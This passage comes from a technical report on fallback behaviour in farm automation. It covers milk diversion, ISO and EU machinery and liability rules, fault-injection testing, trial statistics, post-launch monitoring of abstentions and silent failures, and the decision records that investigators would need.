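This default makes financial sense because diverting one milking costs far less than spoiling a tank. Suppose one milking yields 11 kg, worth about $5 at illustrative prices, and the farm's tank holds 5,000 kg, worth $2,250. Diversion then saves money on average whenever the chance of spoiling the tank is above about 0.2%. The real threshold may be lower, because a tanker often mixes milk from several farms. The ordinance provides for testing tankers for drug residues, and a positive result can condemn the whole load.

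The diversion valve should rest in the divert position and need power to send milk to the tank. The ordinance already requires this of pasteurizers, where the valve that turns back milk that hasn't reached the legal temperature must divert the flow automatically if it loses power. With the opposite design, a power fault during the milking of a treated cow could let her milk into the tank.

Diverting the milk of every unidentified cow gets expensive if the antenna that reads the collars breaks, because the system then can't identify any of the herd. With 60 cows each giving 30 kg a day, the farm would lose 1,800 kg of milk, or about $810, each day. The alert should therefore distinguish one unread collar from a broken antenna. If the antenna is broken, the farmer can read the ear tags and enter each cow's number by hand until it is repaired.

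A cow's milk should be sent to the tank again only when the reason for diverting it has gone. If the reason was an infection, someone checks the udder and the milk. After a drug treatment, the required waiting period has to pass, even if the sensor readings are normal.

If a milking robot can't milk at all, its exit gate should open so the cow isn't trapped. A robot that handles 150 milkings a day falls 25 behind if it stops for four hours, so it should phone the farmer even at night.

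### What the ISO standards ask of a safe state

In safety engineering, a machine's safe state is the condition it should enter after a fault. For a driverless tractor, this often means stopping, but the choice must be based on a risk assessment.

ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO 18497-1, 2024) sets out design principles for farm machines with automated functions. It also gives guidance on what manufacturers should tell users about safe working and the risks that remain. It replaced a 2018 edition and is the first of four parts. The others cover systems that protect against obstacles, the zones where autonomous machines operate, and how to verify that machines meet the principles.

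Part 1 leaves detailed design and verification requirements to other documents, and it excludes forestry and operations on public roads. A buyer who is told only that a tractor follows Part 1 therefore doesn't know how far from a child it will stop, or what it will do if it loses track of its position halfway across a road. The buyer has to ask for the risk assessment behind the chosen safe state and the results for the other parts.

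ISO 25119 covers the electronics that have to bring the machine to that state. For each function, the manufacturer judges how severe an injury a failure could cause, how often people are exposed and whether someone could still avoid the harm. These judgments determine the required performance level, from "a", the least demanding, to "e". Steering will generally need a higher level than a work light.

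In a tractor's safety assessment, removing the driver has the most effect on whether a person can prevent a fault from causing harm. A driver who feels the steering pull to one side can brake, but nobody can do that in an empty cab. The electronics therefore have to detect the fault and stop the tractor before it leaves the field, and they may need a second sensor or brake circuit in case the first fails. A manufacturer that reuses an assessment made for a tractor with a driver will probably set the required safety level too low for a driverless one.

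### The EU Machinery Regulation from January 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions lists the official correction to this date from 14 January, which some older guides still give. In January 2026, several industry groups asked to delay the regulation's cybersecurity provisions in CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old Directive before that date.

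The Regulation excludes farm tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. A driverless tractor and its mounted sprayer may therefore have to comply with different laws, although a safe stop depends on both machines.

For the machines it covers, the Regulation requires that control system faults and interruptions to power or communications don't lead to hazardous situations, but it doesn't prescribe a single fallback. After an interruption the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command. If a stopped part can drift from its position, the manufacturer must prevent this or make it harmless, which matters for a machine parked on a slope.

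Restarting normally requires a person to operate a control. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard, and releasing an emergency stop must never restart the machine. Rometron's manual warns that the WEED-IT switches on automatically when it receives enough voltage from the battery. Under these rules, the designer has to make sure that powering up the electronics can't open the nozzles.

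The Regulation also bars a machine with self-evolving behaviour from acting outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. A tractor that has stopped for 50 harmless tufts of grass therefore must not learn to ignore low obstacles if one of them could be a child lying down. Manufacturers must make it possible to record the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. That record is for the authorities, so a farmer who wants to investigate a stop needs a separate log.

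Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, describes it as a way for a supervisor to receive information from the machine and stop it safely from a distance.

The Regulation defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health. Missed weeds and a spoiled tank of milk don't fit that definition, so a machine can comply and still have a poor fallback for the crop or the milk. But sprayers must meet some environmental requirements, which are in a separate section on machinery for applying pesticides.

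*Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, explains that a July 2026 amendment will move the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write these requirements so that they apply from 2 August 2028. They cover matters such as risk management, data quality and the reporting of serious incidents.

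The new requirements will apply only if the AI performs a safety function and the machine is in a category that may need outside assessment. Software that recognises people in front of a driverless machine could meet both conditions, while software that finds weeds to save herbicide probably won't. The UK government expects few current machines to qualify. Until the new requirements take effect, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI complies, but EUROGIP stresses that the Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full.

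## Testing and monitoring the fallback

A fallback may run only a few times a year, so a fault in it can stay hidden until a storm or power cut triggers the fallback. The designer therefore has to trigger it on purpose before the product goes on sale, and keep checking it afterwards.

### Removing, freezing, delaying and corrupting inputs

Fault injection means deliberately putting faults into a system and recording how it responds. In *AgriSense*, Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026) did this to a simulated greenhouse with a spraying robot. A check on the AI model's inputs rejected all 52 test cases in which an input was missing, stale or out of step with the others. But it accepted all 64 cases with an extreme or non-finite value, and it accepted a reading dated in the future. Testing only with unplugged sensors would have missed these failures. A separate guard on the robot's controller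 rejected all 90 of its test faults, which included out-of-range commands.

Each input therefore needs several tests. For an irrigation controller they might be:

| Test | How to do it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Unplug the soil probe or block the weather feed | Record the value as missing, switch to a substitute or default, alert the farmer |
| Freeze | Repeat the last reading with new timestamps | Flag the stuck value within the time limit |
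| Delay | Hold back two days of readings, then send them all at once | Go by the time of measurement and treat them as old |
| Corrupt | Send −9999, a spike, a constant error and a slowly growing one | Reject impossible values; catch the slow error before it changes the watering |

For each test, the tester records whether and how quickly the system detected the problem, what it did, and what the user saw. The tester checks what the user saw on a farmer's phone, because an alert in the server's log may never have reached the farmer.

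Ahmed and Hasan (2025), in *Weather-Driven Agricultural Decision-Making Using Digital Twins Under Imperfect Conditions*, describe a way to test the effects of faulty sensor data without disturbing a working farm. Their software copies the data stream from weather stations in a commercial orchard and adds spikes, oscillations, drift or a constant bias to the copy. One use is to see how these faults affect predictions of fruit surface temperature, which growers use to decide when to start cooling. Ahmed and Hasan point out that models for farm decisions often assume fault-free sensors.

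Slow errors take the longest to test. If a thermometer's reading drifts upward by 0.1°C a day and the comparison with neighbouring stations flags an error only when it reaches 3°C, the drift goes unnoticed for 30 days. By then the Hargreaves estimate of water use in the earlier tomato example is 7.5% too high, which wastes a little water. A frost alarm set to 30°F on the same thermometer would not sound until the air was at 24.6°F, cold enough to kill half the flowers at full bloom in some years. The tester should therefore judge each fault by its effect on every decision that uses the input. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a general test system for robots, injects each fault at four severities, from minor to critical, which helps testers find the smallest error that does harm.

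Faults can also occur after the decision. *BT-Agent* (2026) tests robots by having some actions report success when they are incomplete. On a farm, a tester could wedge a valve open while its controller reports it closed, and see whether the flow meter triggers an alarm. *BT-Agent* also runs the same tasks without faults, so that the tester can tell which errors the faults caused.

After single faults, the next step is to test pairs. With eight inputs and four tests for each, there are 32 single faults and 448 pairs on different inputs. Software can run all of these on recorded data overnight. On the machine itself, the tester can start with pairs that share a cause, such as two sensors on one battery. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) reports that a short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium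 by 2.2%, a longer outage of two by 5.1%, and the longest, of several, by 6.3%. Because the number of sensors and the length of the outage increased together, these results can't separate the two effects. A farm test should vary one at a time.

If removing an input changes nothing, the system may have compensated well, or it may never have used the input. The greenhouse model chose the right zone in 43 of 44 test cases. Saad Saoud and colleagues retrained one version without images and another without text, and each also got 43 right. Covering the camera would therefore have been a poor test of how well the model copes with a missing image when it chooses a zone.

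### Unfamiliar crops, diseases and regions

Saad Saoud and colleagues also show why testing on the supplier's own photographs is not enough. Their best image classifier correctly identified 99.3% of PlantVillage test images, but only 27.2% of 238 photographs from another collection. Blurring the PlantVillage images cut one network's accuracy from 98.6% to 36.9%, while the best classifier's accuracy fell only to 85.5%.

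A system that is right only about a quarter of the time should abstain on most cases, so the tester should draw its risk–coverage curve using photographs from outside its training data. These should include diseases and crops left out of training, photographs from other regions, and poor photographs of common diseases, with separate results for each group. Seasons held out of training serve the same purpose for forecast models.

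Tests of a chatbot also need questions that combine familiar parts in a dangerous way. An agronomist can write these from the warnings on product labels by pairing each herbicide with a crop it kills. The set should include Wu's question about sesame, along with misspelled, spoken and translated versions of it.

### Replaying past seasons

The default needs testing against past weather because it will often run in the worst conditions. Suppose the soil under a tomato crop can lose another 25 mm of water before the plants suffer. If the default applies 3 mm a day and the crop uses 7 mm, the soil loses 4 mm a day and the default is safe for six days. In a heatwave, when the crop uses 9 mm a day, it is safe for only four. A five-day limit on the default would therefore be safe in most of the record but not in the hottest weeks, while a three-day limit would be safe in both.

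As in tests of substitute readings, choosing outage days at random makes the fallback look better than it is. Suppose the default costs the farmer an average of $5 an acre on an ordinary day and $100 on a stormy day, and one day in ten is stormy. Random outages would cost an average of $14.50 an acre. If half of real outages happen in storms, the average is actually $52.50. The tester should use the dates of real outages where they exist. Otherwise, the tester can simulate an outage of fixed length starting on each day of the season and report the worst result as well as the average.

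### Rehearsing the handover and the return

To rehearse a handover, the tester sends advisers a case with a known answer and a real deadline, at an awkward time such as a Friday evening in June. The tester then checks that the right person received it, the file was complete and the answer reached the farmer's phone in time. A test case sent at half past one in the afternoon would have revealed that the specialists in Delhi turned their server down over lunch. In some rehearsals, nobody should reply, so that the tester can check whether the farmer is told that the default applies.

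The return to normal operation needs as much testing as the switch to fallback. Testers can restore the connection for ten minutes and cut it again, or reconnect a sensor with nine days of readings missing. They should also restart a machine halfway through a job. The software should stay in fallback until the readings have passed their checks for a set time, or an unreliable connection will switch it back and forth repeatedly. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) reports that misjudging whether a pick had succeeded and recovering poorly from faults prolonged a picking robot's downtime.

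### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 trials, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this shortcut, which drug researchers call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, so the designer needs about 460 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1%.

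A single failure raises the requirement to about 475 trials. If the designer then fixes the fault, the earlier trials tested different software, so the count should start again.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the fallback runs. If 10,000 farms each have five outages a season, it means 500 failures a season. Testing against a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials, which is practical with replayed data but rarely in a field.

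A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of reliability. The greenhouse robot completed ten of ten ordinary routes, but Saad Saoud and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could still be as low as 72%. The number of failures found also depends on how thoroughly testers look for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials, and it also applies to farm tests that count only the failures somebody happened to report.

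The arithmetic also assumes independent trials. Three hundred readings from one farm in one storm share the same soil, sensors, installer and weather, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. Saad Saoud and colleagues make the same distinction about the 5,000 checks in one of their robot's missions, which they don't count as separate interventions. A rough correction from survey statistics is

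effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials on each farm and ρ measures how alike the results on one farm are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 trials on each of ten farms and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 trials are worth 44, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 7%. If all 300 come from one farm, they are worth about five, and the failure rate could be as high as 45%. Trials without failures can't provide a value for ρ, so the designer has to borrow one from something that does vary, such as the sensors' errors. It is usually better to add farms than trials.

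### Published tests of farm systems

Few fault-injection studies of farm systems appear to report counts. *AgriSense* is the most detailed example, and it is entirely simulated. Saad Saoud and colleagues also injected nine faults after the robot had received permission to treat a plant. The robot stopped every time and released no spray afterwards. But it was almost at rest when those faults occurred, and the study did not test whether it could restart safely.

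Other studies measure how reliably a machine does its normal job. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) reports an 80.0% success rate over 1,738 selected picking cycles in two Washington orchards. Some picks failed because leaves hid the fruit. *Autonomous Sensor Exchange and Calibration for Cornstalk Nitrate Monitoring Robot* (2024) reports that 10 of 30 attempts to insert a sensor into a maize stalk failed. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. Calibration succeeded 63% of the time.

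*Agibot* (2026) comes closer to testing a safeguard. It compares a farm robot with and without a verification step on a test course, over 50 trials and 1,300 opportunities to act. Verification helped most on thin soil, where successful actions per trial rose from 24.4 to 25.6 out of 26. It added 63 to 80 seconds to each trial. According to the paper, these results don't establish reliability at field scale.

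None of these success rates measures how often a robot detects its own failures, which a farmer needs to know to judge the fallback. A robot that fails to pick one apple in five is a nuisance if it detects every failure. But if a robot misplaces a nitrate sensor and reports the reading anyway, the farmer may apply the wrong amount of fertiliser.

### What to measure in use

After launch, the supplier can calculate these measures each week:

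| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Silent failure rate | Confident outputs given without warning on missing, faulty or unfamiliar input ÷ all cases with such input |
| Coverage | Cases answered ÷ all cases |
| Needless abstentions | Abstentions where the withheld answer was right ÷ all abstentions |
| Time in fallback | Hours in fallback ÷ hours in operation |
| Referrals answered in time | Answers that arrived before the farmer's deadline ÷ all referrals |
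| Loss after a default | Total cost above that of the best action in hindsight ÷ number of times the default ran |

Silent failures produce no warning, so reviewers have to estimate their rate by checking a random sample of answered cases against the raw inputs. To measure needless abstentions, the service has to save the answer that the software withheld and later find out what was wrong with the plant. Unanswered referrals must stay in the denominator, or a service could improve its score by ignoring difficult cases.

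A falling abstention rate is easy to misread because it can mean either that fewer cases are unfamiliar to the system or that the detector has stopped catching them. The first detector in the earlier example withheld 124 of 1,000 photographs when 100 were unfamiliar. If the supplier then trains the classifier on the most common new diseases, leaving ten unfamiliar photographs in every 1,000, the detector withholds about 57 photographs and misses about two unfamiliar ones. If an update instead breaks the detector so that it accepts every unfamiliar photograph, it withholds 45 and misses all 100 unfamiliar ones.

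The supplier can tell a working detector from a broken one that accepts everything by submitting 50 photographs of diseases deliberately kept out of training. A working detector should reject about 39 of them. A count below about 33 is unlikely to be due to chance and is a reason to investigate. The rejection rate in normal use can also fall because farmers with difficult questions have given up, so the supplier should also monitor who has stopped asking.

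### Who gets refused

An average abstention rate can hide a group of farmers whom the system serves poorly. Suppose a service gets 9,000 questions a day about a main crop and 1,000 about a minor crop, and abstains on 10% of the main-crop questions and 34% of the minor-crop questions. The overall rate is 12.4%, which looks acceptable, but growers of the minor crop get no answer about a third of the time. If the supplier then halves abstentions on the main crop, the overall rate falls to 7.9%, while the rate for the minor crop stays at 34%.

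The system is likely to refuse to answer most often for farmers who are poorly represented in the data. The classifier was trained on few photographs of their crops, so its confidence is low, and the detector flags the leaves as unfamiliar. A speech model that handles their language poorly makes refusal even more likely. These farmers may also have the fewest advisers who speak their language.

The system may also fail in the opposite way, by giving confident wrong answers, so the supplier should split every measure by group, including the silent failure rate. Li and colleagues recommend dividing validation data by crop, task, region and risk level. A service that accepts speech should also divide it by language. Small groups need longer measurement periods. With 60 questions a month, an observed rate of 33% could reflect a true rate between about 23% and 46%.

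Lowering the confidence threshold for the minor crop would equalise refusal rates, but it would give those farmers more wrong answers. Labelled local photographs and more adviser time are better remedies, though they take longer.

### Records an investigator would need

Wu's chat log showed which herbicides the chatbot chose, but not why. An investigator would also have needed the web pages it retrieved and the version of the model.

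For any farm system, the record of a decision should include:

- the farmer's own words, photographs and raw readings, with times of measurement and arrival
- fault flags, substitute values, confidence and unfamiliarity scores
- the versions of the model, thresholds, default and product register
- the output, what the screen displayed, and whether the alert arrived
- when a person received the case, what they saw and what they answered
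- what the machine did, from its own sensors as well as from the commands it received

Li and colleagues would also log refusals and cases with insufficient evidence, which are easy to leave out because nothing seems to have happened. The machine should store its own copy of the log, since a network failure may be part of the incident. Farmers' photographs and locations are personal, so the supplier needs rules on who can see them.

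### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes such records more important. It covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but a correction moved it one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

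The start date is firm, but a directive generally binds companies only through national law, and countries are adopting those laws at different times. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished theirs: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany followed on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland still hadn't published a draft.

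The main change is that software now counts as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that cloud services count too, and that the rules treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

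The Directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, which would almost certainly include a crop grown for sale, and only natural persons can claim. A European farmer in Wu's position couldn't use it to recover the value of his sesame. He would have to rely on his contract or on national law, which the Directive leaves in place. The Directive does cover a farmer injured by a driverless tractor, or a neighbour whose garden is ruined by a sprayer. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

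Several provisions apply to fallback. A court must consider foreseeable use and the effect of other products connected to the software, so a maker can't easily disclaim responsibility for a failed sensor. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a frost alarm is, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. A maker can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the maker's control. A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person, so a warning that AI output may contain errors doesn't waive it, although the court can consider warnings when deciding whether the product was defective.

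Courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't comply, they presume that the product was defective. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, on the German draft, lists design records, test material and monitoring data among the things a court may demand. The final German law extends disclosure to third parties, such as software suppliers, but courts don't presume a defect if a third party refuses.

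A maker has to prove its own defences against a claim, so testing less and writing less down may not make it safer, even though a record of known failures helps the claimant. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. That would be hard to argue about a defect in handling missing readings if a tester could have found it by unplugging a sensor. Compensation may also be lower if the farmer was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring an alert, but the maker would need a record that the alert reached the farmer.

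The time limits for liability claims suggest how long to keep the records. Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, as an illness caused by pesticide exposure might be. A log kept for only the one year set by the Machinery Regulation could be deleted before a claim begins.
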